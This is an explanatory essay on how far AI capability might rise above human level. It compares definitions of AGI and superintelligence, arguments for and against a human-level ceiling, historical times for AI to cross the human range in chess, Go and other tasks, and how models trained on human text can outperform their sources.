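# How far above human level AI could go, and how to test claims of superintelligence one capability at a time

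## What "human level" and "superintelligence" mean, and where AI might stop

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) commonly describe what a system can do by comparing it with people. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system about as capable as a typical human across most cognitive tasks, meaning tasks that don't require a body. Superintelligence, or artificial superintelligence (ASI), is an AI system far more capable than humans across virtually all cognitive tasks. Computers overtook the best humans at arithmetic and chess long ago, but people disagree about whether AI progress will level off near human performance, somewhat above it or far above it, and in how many abilities. People who disagree about this are often comparing AI with different humans.

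### Which humans?

Suppose one adult in five plays chess, and a program beats half of those players. The program is at the median among players, but it beats nine in ten adults overall, since it would also beat everyone who never learned the rules. It loses every game against grandmasters. Only the human baseline differs between these comparisons, meaning the people the program is compared with and the tools and time they get. Chess also has a wide human range, the span from weak to world-best human performance on one task, and "human level" could mean any point in it.

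The same ambiguity affects famous machines. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in a match in 1997, and the Go program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, in 2016. Each machine lost at least one game in its match. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) places both at or above the 99th percentile of skilled humans and reserves its top rank, better than every human, for later programs such as AlphaZero and Stockfish.

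Comparisons with humans also depend on which tools the humans may use. A grandmaster who can consult Stockfish plays about as well as Stockfish, so the program beats all humans only if they play without a chess engine. Morris and colleagues leave open whether the people in a comparison should have tools, and suggest that the answer depends on the task. They note that a driver with none of today's safety aids is a poor comparison for a self-driving car, because real drivers have some of them.

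*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a later Google DeepMind paper, proposes a general baseline drawn from a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. People and machines would get the same instructions, answer format and access to tools, and the machine's result would be the percentage of the sample that it outperforms. This baseline is much less demanding than a sample of skilled practitioners. On a chess test, the top one percent of the adult sample would probably be good club players, and a system could beat nearly all of those players and still lose to a professional. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that no practical sample is likely to contain the full range of human ability, so even a system at the 99th percentile on everything would need further scrutiny.

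### AGI

Mark Gubrud used the term AGI in a 1997 article on military technology, and Shane Legg, now at Google DeepMind, coined it independently in 2001. Legg's definition, a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do, is close to the one given above. OpenAI's charter instead defines AGI as systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) includes a definition that requires AI to perform all human cognitive skills better than the smartest humans, which many people would call superintelligence. Two forecasts of "AGI by 2030" can therefore be about very different machines.

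Morris and colleagues proposed rating AI systems on two axes, performance and generality. Performance is how well a system does a task compared with adults who have the relevant skill, so a test of English writing would compare it only with people who are literate and fluent in English. Generality is how many tasks the system does at that standard. The table lists their levels with some of their examples, which they say are placed only approximately.

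| Level | Threshold | Narrow systems | General systems, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | SHRDLU, an early rule-based program | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
| 2, Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None |
| 3, Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None |
| 4, Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
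| 5, Superhuman | Better than all humans | AlphaZero, Stockfish, AlphaFold | None (this cell is ASI) |

A general system is rated at the level it reaches on most tasks, though it may do better on some. ChatGPT in 2023 wrote short essays at level 2, but its overall rating was level 1 because most of its other abilities were weaker. Level 2, "Competent AGI", comes nearest to what most writers mean by AGI. A system at this level would match the median skilled adult on most tasks. No one person has the skills of an average lawyer, programmer, translator and chemist, so such a system would have a broader range of skills than any individual.

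Generality is the weaker axis. Morris and colleagues decline to say what share of tasks counts as "most", though they guess it will be very high and probably below 100 percent. They also classify systems only as narrow or general. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports a criticism by Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), who object to treating generality as all or nothing and propose five degrees of it.

### Superintelligence

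The best-known definition comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) describes a superintelligence as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". Bostrom also defines it more loosely as outperforming the best current human minds "across many very general cognitive domains", a wording that the AI researcher Yorick Wilks (2019) quotes in a critical lecture. Wilks points out that a chess program would qualify if the definition didn't require many domains. Neither definition specifies how large the margin must be, or whether the humans may work together.

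Morris and colleagues answer the first of these by dropping "greatly". They define ASI as AI that outperforms 100 percent of humans on a wide range of tasks, by any margin. It could also do things no human can, such as decoding thoughts from brain signals. However, they compare it with individual people, not with groups.

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues), a Google DeepMind paper released in June 2026 and since revised, sets a far higher bar. It defines AGI as a system at the median human level on most cognitive tasks, and ASI as one that reliably beats large groups of experts on virtually all tasks. Its example of such a group is tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years, with the technology and accumulated knowledge available in 2010. The system should also be at least ten times faster than the group. If the group had 30,000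 experts, the system would have to outdo 300,000 years of skilled work within a year.

A group of that size is roughly an entire specialised research field or a large corporation. It makes a fair opponent because an AI system can itself run as millions of simultaneous copies, and Genewein and colleagues want to avoid deciding where one system ends and a collective begins. They limit the group to 2010 technology because people become more capable as their tools improve, so a comparison with "humans" has no fixed level. In the extreme case, humans could match any superintelligence by building one and handing it the task. Genewein and colleagues judge that ten years with 2010 technology would not be enough to do that. Even chess is a demanding test under this condition, because engines could already beat the world champion by 2010. The experts could spend their decade improving an engine, and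 the AI system would have to beat the result.

Genewein and colleagues consider another definition, under which a system is superintelligent once adding a large group of humans to it makes virtually no difference to its performance. They set it aside, partly because it would probably set an even higher bar, and partly because readers might wrongly conclude that humans would be obsolete, when people would still have to use the system to get outputs they find worthwhile.

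Behind these informal bars stands a formal measure, the Legg-Hutter score, which averages an agent's performance over every task that a computer could in principle pose. In symbols,

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ),

where π is the agent, the sum runs over all computable environments μ, V is the total reward that the agent can expect in μ, and K is the length of the shortest program that produces μ. Simple environments thus count for more than complicated ones. The score makes intelligence a continuum, with AGI and ASI as regions along it and a theoretical agent called AIXI at the top. But nobody can compute the score, or AIXI. Genewein and colleagues use it to give the idea of general intelligence a formal footing, and two systems with similar scores may be good at quite different things.

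These choices affect the answer to "will there be superintelligence?" A machine that beat every individual expert in every field would be an ASI under Morris and colleagues' definition but might fall well short of Genewein and colleagues'. Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* sets a similarly high bar, describing superintelligence as capable of intellectual feats beyond any human or collection of humans. Genewein and colleagues admit that a test for their definition would be unworkable if it needed thousands of experts for years, so people might not readily recognise a system that met it.

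### Five pictures of where progress ends

One possibility is a human-level ceiling, where AI capability stops rising at or near the best human performance. Genewein and colleagues credit one argument that could support this to their co-author Alexander Lerchner. Today's models learn mostly from text and other products of human thought, which rely on concepts people have already formed. Lerchner argues that computation cannot discover basic new concepts without an experiencing agent to connect symbols with physical reality. If he is right, a single AI system might stall around the level of AGI, ahead of people only in speed and memory.

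The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that the limit lies instead in the tasks. Every task has a ceiling, the best score any system could reach, and the distance from the best human performance to that ceiling is the headroom. Narayanan and Kapoor think the headroom is small in many tasks that matter. In forecasting political events, for example, much of the error comes from chance, which more intelligence would not remove. On this view, AI will modestly outperform trained people at such tasks before reaching the ceiling, although chess shows that some tasks have a lot of headroom.

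AI might also end up far above humans in some capabilities and level with or below them in others, an unevenness usually called jaggedness. Among the works discussed here, Burnell and colleagues come closest to this view. They treat jaggedness as a fact about current systems and would report a separate result for each of ten mental faculties, from perception to social cognition. They also think it likely that some features of human cognition do not matter for machines and that machines have processes humans lack, so there is little reason to expect the two to have the same strengths. These claims do not imply that the unevenness will last. It would be permanent only if the weak abilities stopped improving before they caught up.

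Bostrom has the most expansive view, in which AI could go far above humans in nearly everything. His main reason is that the human brain has constraints that a computer does not share. Machines can have more processing power and memory, may have better architectures and learning methods, and can copy themselves along with everything they have learned. He presents superintelligence as something people may one day be able to build, which is a weaker claim than predicting that they will.

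Genewein and colleagues also describe a mixed case, in which individual systems stall near human level while the supply of computing power keeps growing. People could then run millions of these systems and organise them into firms, markets or research institutes, which might become superhuman even if no member was a genius. The researchers think AI is unlikely to level off near human intelligence once collectives are counted, but they leave open how many kinds of problem such a group could solve. Their definition allows one ASI to consist of millions of interacting instances, so a sufficiently capable collective would count as superintelligence. Someone who applied the word only to single systems could agree on all the facts and still report that AI had stopped at human level.

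### Three things called a plateau

All of these pictures involve progress levelling off somewhere, and reports that AI "has hit a plateau" can refer to quite different events.

A model may really stop improving. Genewein and colleagues give an example from test-time scaling, which means letting a finished model do more computation on each question. With today's models, the gains flatten out fairly quickly as the computation grows. This plateau in capability applies only to test-time scaling. A larger model or a better training method could still raise the level at which performance flattens out.

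Alternatively, a test may stop registering improvement. Researchers call a test saturated when the best scores are so close to the maximum that even a much stronger model could barely raise them. Genewein and colleagues write that many existing tests face rapid saturation, including GPQA, which tests expert-level knowledge, and FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems. Comparisons with humans have the same limit. A system that beats everyone in the sample is already at the top of the scale and stays there however much it improves, so the top level in the table cannot separate AlphaZero from a better player. Only a harder test can show whether a model has stalled or is still improving beyond what the old test can measure. Genewein and colleagues regard a practical test of general ability in the superhuman range as an unsolved problem.

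Finally, capability may keep rising while outcomes in the world stop changing. An AI system might propose new drugs or physical theories at digital speed, but testing them can still require slow chemical or biological experiments that simulation cannot always replace. Law, cost and awkward interfaces can also limit an ability's effect, which is one reason Morris and colleagues define AGI by what a system could do rather than by its deployment. Outcomes can also change a great deal while capability barely rises. Genewein and colleagues describe a future of "Cognitive Industrialization", in which the best models improve little further but existing abilities become so cheap and widespread that they transform work anyway.

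## Is there anything special about human level?

To reject the human-level ceiling, someone need not believe that AI will improve for ever. They need only believe that whatever eventually stops it is unlikely to do so just where the best humans happen to be. The usual case for this has four premises:

- Human brains work within physical limits that computers do not share.
- Natural selection did not make those brains as intelligent as they could be.
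- Machines already outperform the best humans at some tasks.
- Nobody has found a mechanism that would stop machines from doing so at other tasks.

If the points about brains and natural selection hold, minds more capable than ours are possible. Those points don't show that people can build such minds, so the record of existing machines matters.

### Brains and natural selection

A human brain has to fit inside a skull that can pass through the birth canal. It runs on about 20 watts, which is already roughly a fifth of what the body uses at rest. Bostrom writes in *Superintelligence* that neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while the processors of 2014 ran at about two billion cycles a second, ten million times faster. Signals travel along nerve fibres at up to about 120 metres per second, while optical links between processors carry them at the speed of light.

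These numbers compare parts, though, and slow parts can make up a powerful machine. A brain has tens of billions of neurons that work at the same time, and each may combine thousands of inputs. Brains may even have the more energy-efficient design, since Genewein and colleagues note that analog computation could in principle use less energy than digital computation. The more important difference is that an adult's brain can't become ten times larger, while engineers can build a computer that fills a warehouse and draws millions of times as much power as a brain.

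Genewein and colleagues also discuss N. Lawrence's argument that one of the brain's limits may help it. People take in and give out information much more slowly than they can process it internally, and Lawrence argues that this forces them to build deep models of the world and think in abstractions. A computer with fast inputs and outputs might never acquire such abstractions because it might not need them. Models trained on human data seem to pick up human abstractions to some degree, but Genewein and colleagues consider it unclear whether that is enough. If Lawrence is right, engineers could still try to build a similar bottleneck into a machine.

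Bostrom argues that nothing in our evolutionary history would have pushed human intelligence to a maximum. Natural selection favours a bigger brain only while its benefits for leaving descendants outweigh the extra food and the harder births. He thinks humans are probably the least intelligent species that could have started a technological civilisation, because a slightly less capable ancestor would have started one first if it could. That would put us near the bottom of the range of minds that can do science.

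That last step assumes that civilisation followed fairly soon after brains became good enough. Deutsch (2019) gives a reason to doubt this in *Beyond Reward and Punishment*. He thinks people were capable of creative thought for hundreds of thousands of years before they made much progress, because their cultures suppressed new ideas. If so, our ancestors may have been above the minimum for a long time. However, his account also supports the claim that natural selection did not optimise brains for discovery. Progress was so slow that in a typical generation nobody benefited from it, so he concludes that the brain evolved because preserving existing knowledge was an advantage.

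Physics and logic limit every intelligence. Genewein and colleagues mention three physical limits: Landauer's principle, which sets a minimum energy for erasing information, Bremermann's limit on the speed of computation, and the Bekenstein bound on how much information a finite space with finite energy can contain. There are also problems that no program can solve in general. These limits apply to brains as much as to computers, and none of them depends on what humans can do.

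A mind far above human level could be possible in principle and still need too much computing power to build by any known method. Programs can approximate AIXI, the theoretical agent at the top of the Legg-Hutter intelligence scale, and they improve as they get more computing power. But the brute-force versions need very rapidly growing amounts of it to make steady gains in intelligence.

### The "no human ceiling" assumption

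*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah et al., 2025) bases Google DeepMind's safety planning on the explicit assumption that advances in AI will not stop once a system matches the most capable human at a given task. In a summary quoted in The Decoder's *Google Deepmind says AGI might outthink humans by 2030*, the researchers say that under the current approach to AI, broadly interpreted, they "do not see any fundamental blockers that limit AI systems to human-level capabilities".

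They present this as something to prepare for, which is a weaker claim than a forecast. If AI may become more capable than the people who supervise it, they will need AI to help them check its work. Samuel Albanie, who worked mainly on the paper's assumptions, agreed in episode 45 of the podcast AXRP (Filan, 2025) that this one basically means AI can be smarter and more capable than humans. He also co-wrote *From AGI to ASI* with Genewein and others, so the two DeepMind papers are not independent judgements against a ceiling.

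Chess is the researchers' clearest evidence. The best program had an Elo rating of 3643 in 2024, while the highest rating a human has reached is 2882, by Magnus Carlsen in 2014. The Elo system turns a difference in ratings, d, into an expected score per game:

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

Here d is 761 and E is about 0.988, so the program should score nearly 99 points in 100 games against Carlsen at his peak, counting a draw as half a point. This figure is rough because the engine ratings on such lists come from games against other engines, while Carlsen's came from games against people.

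The researchers also cite programs for Go and the Japanese board game shogi, and IBM's Watson, which beat two of the strongest players of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. Outside games, they include AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional structure from its amino acid sequence more accurately than the most capable scientists.

Machines beat every human at chess, so human level isn't a ceiling on all tasks, but it might still be a ceiling on open-ended work. Deutsch argues against generalising from chess because every improvement in chess programs since Alan Turing designed one in 1948 has come from confining the search more narrowly to moves likely to lead to a fixed goal. He thinks this method prevents a program from changing its goals or inventing a new game, which a general intelligence must be able to do.

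The DeepMind researchers answer the worry about narrowness by pointing to a trend. Deep Blue could only play chess. GPT-3 in 2020 could translate, answer questions and do basic arithmetic, and OpenAI's o1 in 2024 was more accurate than people with PhDs on a test of graduate-level science. In 2025 the researchers still rated general systems well below human experts on many tasks. The evidence has grown since then. Genewein and colleagues list achievements of frontier models that include a proof about the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, and draft patches for nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux kernel. This is specialist work, but we can't infer from a list of successes how many tasks will eventually be on it.

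The researchers' remaining argument is that they looked for a principled reason why AI would stop improving at the level of the best humans and did not find one. They call this evidence "somewhat anecdotal". To support it, they observe that many superhuman systems work quite differently from people, so human limits may not carry over, and that capability has so far risen with computing power. But capability could have risen this way even if a ceiling lies ahead. Some people have also proposed principled reasons. Lerchner argues that machines cannot form basic new concepts, and Deutsch makes an argument that would limit how different from us a thinking machine could be.

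### Are humans universal explainers?

In computer science, a computer is universal, or Turing-complete, if it can run any program that any other computer can run, given enough time and memory. A laptop can do every calculation a supercomputer can, though it might need centuries. Deutsch holds that all thinking is computation and that the human brain is universal in this sense. He concludes that people can think anything an artificial general intelligence can, except where they lack speed or memory. He expects technology to remove those differences too, because people could use the same hardware to speed up their own thinking.

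In *David Deutsch*, an episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast, Deutsch considered the astronomer Martin Rees's view that some concepts may be beyond us, as quantum mechanics is beyond apes. Deutsch argued that even if grasping such a concept required a special part of the brain, that part would only compute which signals to send to other parts and which chemicals to adjust. He said an artificial device could do the same, and a person who received it could then grasp the concept.

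Deutsch also claims that explanation is universal. He follows the philosopher Karl Popper in thinking that new knowledge comes from guessing and from criticising the guesses. In his view, every thinker, biological or artificial, must create explanations in fundamentally this way, so no thinker can have access to a higher kind of explanation. In an essay on the Oxford Martin School's website, he also argues that AGI must be possible, because computers can in principle emulate anything that physical objects do, and brains are physical objects.

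Patel objected that people don't seem equally able to explain things. He cited a survey that put 21 to 24 percent of Americans at the lowest level of literacy, and said people at that level can't do tasks such as finding the expiry date on a driving licence. He asked whether they could have invented quantum computing. Deutsch thought that, except in cases of brain damage, the obstacle was culture and what people want to learn, and compared it to never learning Mandarin.

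Patel then noted that the IQ scores of identical twins raised in different families correlate at about 0.8, which he took as a sign that differences in brains matter. Deutsch replied that researchers cannot control for everything, and that some unknown feature of how adults treat a child at three or four might produce the correlation.

The test scores Patel cites can't refute a claim about what someone could understand in principle. But Deutsch's answers make his claim hard to test at all. If someone fails to understand an idea after years of trying, Deutsch can always say that they didn't want to understand it enough or came from the wrong culture.

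The step from computing to explaining is also open to question. A universal computer runs whatever program it is given, while an explainer has to come up with the explanation. In *David Deutsch on universal explainers and AI*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one participant says that in kindergarten they could have learned to carry out the operations of Boolean logic, but would not have known what they were for or been able to work them out again after forgetting them. A person might likewise carry out every step of a machine's reasoning with a pencil and still not understand it.

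Differences in speed and memory can also determine what someone can do at all. Deutsch accepts a version of this. The travelling-salesman problem asks for the shortest route through a set of cities, and he notes that a person could not solve some instances within the age of the universe. An idea with more interacting parts than anyone can keep in mind might be out of reach for a similar reason. Notes help, but looking things up takes time, and a person might not live long enough to work the idea out.

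Someone could also accept Deutsch's whole argument and still expect superintelligence. The argument rules out a machine to which we would be as insects are to us, but not one that beats us at everything. A machine that thought exactly as a good scientist does, only 500 times faster, would get through ten years of thinking in about a week. The scientist could follow any one of its thoughts but would never catch up. The definitions of superintelligence discussed earlier depend on performance, so a machine with a large enough lead across virtually all tasks would meet them even if all its thoughts were of a human kind.

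Deutsch would answer that people can add the same speed and memory to themselves. Patel doubted that human brains would be so easy to expand. Until somebody can expand them, the machine will still have more speed and memory. A person who has a faster computer do the thinking is using a tool, which changes the human baseline from a person alone to a person with a computer.

### From the "village idiot" to Einstein

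Machines might eventually surpass the best humans but still take decades to get from poor human performance to excellent. During those decades, observers could mistake slow progress for a ceiling. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for his warnings about AI, argues that AI will cross this range quickly. The gap between a "village idiot" and Albert Einstein seems enormous to us, but he thinks it is tiny on a scale that also includes mice and chimpanzees. Scott Alexander's Slate Star Codex essay *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* illustrates this view with a hypothetical timeline. If AI reached the level of a mouse in 2020 and a chimpanzee in 2030, it might reach the average person on 1 January 2040 and Einstein the next day.

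AI Impacts, a project that studies AI progress, presents evidence in *The range of human intelligence* that this range is substantial. It cites a 1957 finding by William Shockley that the top researchers in a laboratory were often at least ten times as productive as the least productive, who were also the most numerous. In one year of the Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for university students, a third of the entrants scored zero and someone scored 100. Both examples compare people who had already entered the field. AI Impacts cautions that the differences may come from learning or from skills that have little to do with general ability.

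The range is wider still if it includes people who lack the skill. It then starts at zero for almost any cognitive task because, as AI Impacts notes, some people in a coma would fail at it.

Alexander once found Yudkowsky's argument convincing, but he came to doubt it when he saw Katja Grace's work at AI Impacts, which showed that programs had typically taken decades to improve through the human range. In Go, for example, the best program won a prize in 1997 for beating an eleven-year-old who had given it a large head start, and AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in 2016. Alexander tries out several explanations for this gradual improvement on Slate Star Codex.

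Grace's own explanation is that harmful mutations can make people differ a lot in ability even though their brains share one design. Breaking a random part of a machine often makes it worse, but that doesn't mean the machine was easy to design, or that adding a random part would improve it. AI Impacts therefore concludes that we can learn little from these differences about how hard it is to make a human-level AI smarter. Alexander agrees that mutations could make people vary, but he is still puzzled that the variation is so large compared with the gap between a mouse and an average person.

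Another possibility is that the range of human skill in chess is unusually wide because brains are poorly suited to tasks like it. Alexander imagines a girl whose parents have locked her powerful computer so that it runs only the building game Minecraft. She can build a calculator out of blocks inside the game, but it will be extremely slow. A weak chess player may be using the brain in a similarly wasteful way. Driving counts against this explanation. It relies on vision and coordinated movement, which brains are good at, yet when Alexander wrote, self-driving cars seemed to have stalled between the worst and the best human drivers.

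Alexander also considers that an AI may rank within the human range only because its very uneven abilities average out there. A self-driving car, for example, could have superhuman reactions but cope badly with ice. He thinks this happens, but is surprised that the average so often falls within the human range.

Alexander thinks the remaining explanation, that the human range really is vast, fits the data best. As a rough check, he uses the encephalisation quotient, which relates brain size to body size. Mice score 0.5, chimpanzees 2.5 and humans 7.5. The step from mice to chimpanzees is larger than the step from chimpanzees to humans by ratio (five times against three), but smaller by subtraction (2 points against 5). Alexander doesn't know which comparison to use. Until there is a reason to prefer one, the claim that the gap between ordinary people and Einstein is "tiny" has no definite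 meaning.

If the range of human intelligence is vast, AI progressing at a steady rate would need a long time to cross it. But a vast range would also mean that natural selection increased intelligence enormously in a short time, which suggests to Alexander that intelligence is easy to scale up once the basic design exists. He compares it to a hydrogen bomb, which is hard to invent but then easy to enlarge. He admits that this does not match the AI progress he had seen, where improving chess engines and self-driving cars took a lot of work.

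### How long AI took to cross the human range

Past AI progress on individual tasks can be measured on each task's own scale, without comparing the intelligence of Einstein and a mouse. The table gives estimates from AI Impacts. The estimate for image recognition comes from its later study of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

| Task | Part of the human range | Approximate time |
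|---|---|---|
| Chess | Elo 1300 to 2800, about world-champion level | 40 years |
| Go | Most of the range from beginner to top professional | 25 years |
| Checkers | Respectable amateur to world class | 40 years |
| *Jeopardy!* | Lower champion level to above the best champion | 2 to 3 years |
| Image recognition | Untrained person to trained person | 3 years |

The short crossing times cover only part of the range of human skill. AI Impacts guesses that *Jeopardy!* would have taken at least a decade from beginner level, and the figure for images leaves out the years before programs could match an untrained person. Board games also dominate the list, and they may be unusual. Overall, the record is evidence against Yudkowsky's picture for narrow skills. AI Impacts acknowledges that general intelligence may behave differently and that past crossing times are a poorer guide if AI systems begin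 to improve themselves.

In chess, we can also compare progress before and after programs passed the world champion. Programs rose from 1300 to 2800 in forty years, or nearly 38 points a year. From Deep Blue's victory in 1997, at roughly 2800, to the best engine of 2024, they gained about 31 points a year. These rates are approximate, because the ratings come from different pools of players and the second period includes several changes of method. Still, progress continued at a broadly similar pace.

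The table is a biased sample because it mostly contains cases in which AI succeeded. AI Impacts includes one exception, physical manipulation. When it compiled the page, robots were still at the low end of the human range, and it knew of nobody who expected them to reach ordinary human ability soon.

AI passed the human average much faster on ARC-AGI-2, a test made of puzzles with coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few examples of a hidden rule, and the test-taker has to apply the rule to a new grid. Human test-takers averaged 60 percent. OpenAI's o3 scored 3.0 percent in May 2025, and nine months later, in February 2026, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 84.6 percent.

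That is not a crossing time in the same sense as the forty years for chess. The human figure is an average, so a higher score does not mean a system has beaten the best test-takers. AI researchers had also been working on an earlier version of the test since 2019. People who design a new benchmark usually choose problems that current systems cannot do, so the measured period starts late, when much of the necessary progress may already have happened. A system at 84.6 percent can gain at most another 15.4 points, so this test could not show a continued rise like the one in chess ratings.

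### Why progress often slows after AI passes people

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who co-founded Google Brain, teaches in his machine-learning courses that progress is often fast until a system matches people and slower afterwards. Part of his explanation is that people are so good at tasks such as recognising objects in photographs or words in speech that their error rate may be close to the lowest possible, which leaves little room for improvement. This kind of slowdown happens at the task ceiling, so it coincides with human level only where people already perform close to that ceiling, which they did not in chess.

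The rest of Ng's explanation is that people can help a system in several ways while they still outperform it. They can label examples with the right answers, which gives the system more to learn from. They can also look at an example it got wrong and work out why a person would have got it right.

Human performance also helps developers decide what to fix. Suppose a system gets 8 percent of its training examples wrong and 10 percent of new ones. If people get only 1 percent wrong, the system still has a lot to learn from the training examples. If people get 7.5 percent wrong, the system probably has little left to learn from them, and the developers should work on the extra errors it makes on new examples.

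Such help becomes less useful once the system is better than the people who provide it, so these are reasons to expect progress to slow at human level. But the point at which it slows depends heavily on which humans are helping. In an example from Ng, a typical person misreads 3 percent of a set of medical images, a typical doctor 1 percent, an experienced doctor 0.7 percent and a team of experienced doctors 0.5 percent. A system that misreads 0.8 percent has overtaken the typical doctor, but the team can still correct its mistakes. Developers can therefore postpone the slowdown by finding better helpers. They may also find parts of a task where people are still ahead. A speech recogniser that is better than people overall might still be worse at understanding very fast speech, and human transcripts of such speech would then improve it.

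Progress doesn't have to stop at human level. Ng's reasons apply most strongly when the right answers come from human judgement, as they do with labelled photographs. In online advertising and loan approval, where he says systems already do better than people, the answers come from records of who clicked and who repaid. A chess program doesn't need a grandmaster to label its moves either, because it can learn from the results of games against itself.

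## Can AI trained on human data outperform humans?

Chess programs can learn from games against themselves, but the language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT start by learning from text that people wrote. Given a passage, a language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. The first stage of training, called pretraining, adjusts the model so that the token the writer used becomes more probable. This rewards the model for matching what people wrote, whether or not they were right, which is a reason to doubt that it can outperform the people it learned from.

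### The imitation argument

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, put this argument into mathematical form. They imagine k experts who all answer the same kinds of question. Expert i gives answer y to question x with probability f_i(y|x). A model that imitates them perfectly reproduces their average,

f̄(y|x) = (1/k) Σ f_i(y|x).

If R is the average score that someone's answers earn, the model's score is the average of the experts' scores:

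R(f̄) = (1/k) Σ R(f_i) ≤ max R(f_i).

If a model trained on three experts who score 60, 70 and 80 percent matches their average, it will score 70 percent. An average can't be higher than the highest score in it, so the best expert will always do at least as well as the model.

The mathematics is sound, but it depends on three conditions that real models don't have to meet. The model must give each answer exactly as often as the experts do, the experts must all be equally likely to answer any given question, and the model must learn only by imitation. If any of these conditions fails, the model can outperform the best expert it learned from.

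### Removing errors by majority vote

Suppose three doctors choose between two possible diagnoses. Each is right 70 percent of the time, and they make their mistakes independently. The majority is right if all three are right (0.7³ = 0.343) or if exactly two are (3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441), so it is right 78.4 percent of the time. A majority of eleven such doctors is right about 92 percent of the time. But if all the doctors make the same mistakes, the majority is right only 70 percent of the time, no matter how many doctors vote.

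Lowering a language model's temperature, the setting that controls how it chooses between possible tokens, can work like taking a vote among the people it learned from. At a temperature of 1, the model picks tokens in proportion to their probabilities, so it repeats people's mistakes as often as they made them. Near zero, it almost always picks the most probable token, which is roughly the most popular choice among its sources.

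Zhang and colleagues tested this on chess. They drew on about a billion online games from 2023 and trained separate models on games by players rated no higher than 1000, 1300 or 1500. The models saw each game only as a line of text, without the rules, a picture of the board or the players' ratings. Each model then played 300 games against weak settings of the chess engine Stockfish. At a temperature near zero, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500, higher than any player in their training data.

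The model with a limit of 1500 did not exceed its limit. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1000 resembles a player rated 1500 who makes random blunders, but that a player rated 1500 does not resemble a blundering player rated 2000. The stronger players' moves also varied less in positions that came up often, so a vote removed fewer individual errors. Most of the benefit of lowering the temperature came from a small number of positions. It raised the first model's estimated chance of winning by about 2 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 points in some positions.

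All these models still played at an amateur level. Zhang and colleagues write that their results are not evidence that a model can find solutions a human expert could not. A vote lets a model avoid the blunders of individual players, but it can't correct a mistake that most of them make.

Voting can greatly improve accuracy when people make different errors. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model on statements by simulated experts about fictional people and places. Each expert was right about only 20 percent of the facts. With 100 experts, the model answered over 80 percent of questions correctly, because the experts' wrong answers varied and the right answer was usually the most common. Real people often share misconceptions, though, so their errors are rarely this independent.

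### Predicting text can be harder than writing it

Some text takes more skill to predict than to write. Yudkowsky's simplest example, in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), is a web page that lists the product of two prime numbers followed by the primes. The writer only had to choose two primes and multiply them. To predict the primes from the product, a model must factor it, which is far harder than multiplying when the primes are large. A scientist can also run an experiment and report the result in a paper, but a model has to predict that result from the rest of the paper.

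*How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website, the companion to a book Yudkowsky co-wrote, uses the astronomer Tycho Brahe as an example. Brahe recorded the positions of the planets in the late 1500s. A model trained to predict his journal would do better if it could work out where Mars would be each night. Training would therefore favour any part of the model that captured the laws of planetary motion, which Brahe never discovered.

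This example is compatible with Zhang and colleagues' proof, because Brahe wrote down what he saw in the sky instead of predicting it. The proof implies that the model can't be more accurate than his journal, but the journal is much more accurate than any forecast Brahe could have made. Human text contains many records like this, in which people report facts they could not have worked out.

Yudkowsky's critics on LessWrong, the forum where he published the essay, mostly accept that text prediction keeps rewarding improvement beyond human level. Some object to his further claim that a language model's training task is "harder than being an actual human". They argue that a person's task has no upper limit either, since people can always get better at what they try to do. Another objection is that the best possible score on a task doesn't show what a particular system will achieve. Language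 models trained on the paths of orbiting bodies have failed to apply Newton's mechanics, as *If Anyone Builds It* concedes, so a model can evidently learn to predict orbits fairly well without learning the law behind them.

Even a model with superhuman skill might not show it, because text prediction also rewards a model for reproducing human errors. Yudkowsky compares such a model to an actress who plays a careless person. She has to know which mistakes the person would make, but she doesn't have to be careless herself. To get the model's best work, someone has to ask it for something other than a prediction of what a person would write.

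In a 2023 interview, Patel put the imitation argument to Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI. Sutskever suggested asking the model what a person with great insight, wisdom and ability would do, even if no such person exists. Patel asked where the model would get that person's insight. Sutskever replied that it would come from the data of ordinary people, since predicting their words well requires understanding the thoughts and feelings that produced them. He thought a model could extrapolate fairly far from that understanding, though not indefinitely. He did not say how far, and gave no reason in his reply to put the limit either just above human level or a long way beyond it.

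### Combining what different people know

A model that learns from millions of people can also know more than any of them. Lawyers write more about law than chemists do, and chemists write more about chemistry. If people write mainly about what they know, a model that imitates whoever usually writes about a subject will mostly imitate experts. Abreu and colleagues express this condition for two experts, a and b:

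E[(r_a(x) − r_b(x)) · (g(a|x) − g(b|x))] > 0,

where r is how well an expert answers question x, g is the probability that a text about x comes from that expert, and E is the average over all questions. In words, the expert who is better on a question must also tend to be the one who writes about it. The model can't beat both experts without this.

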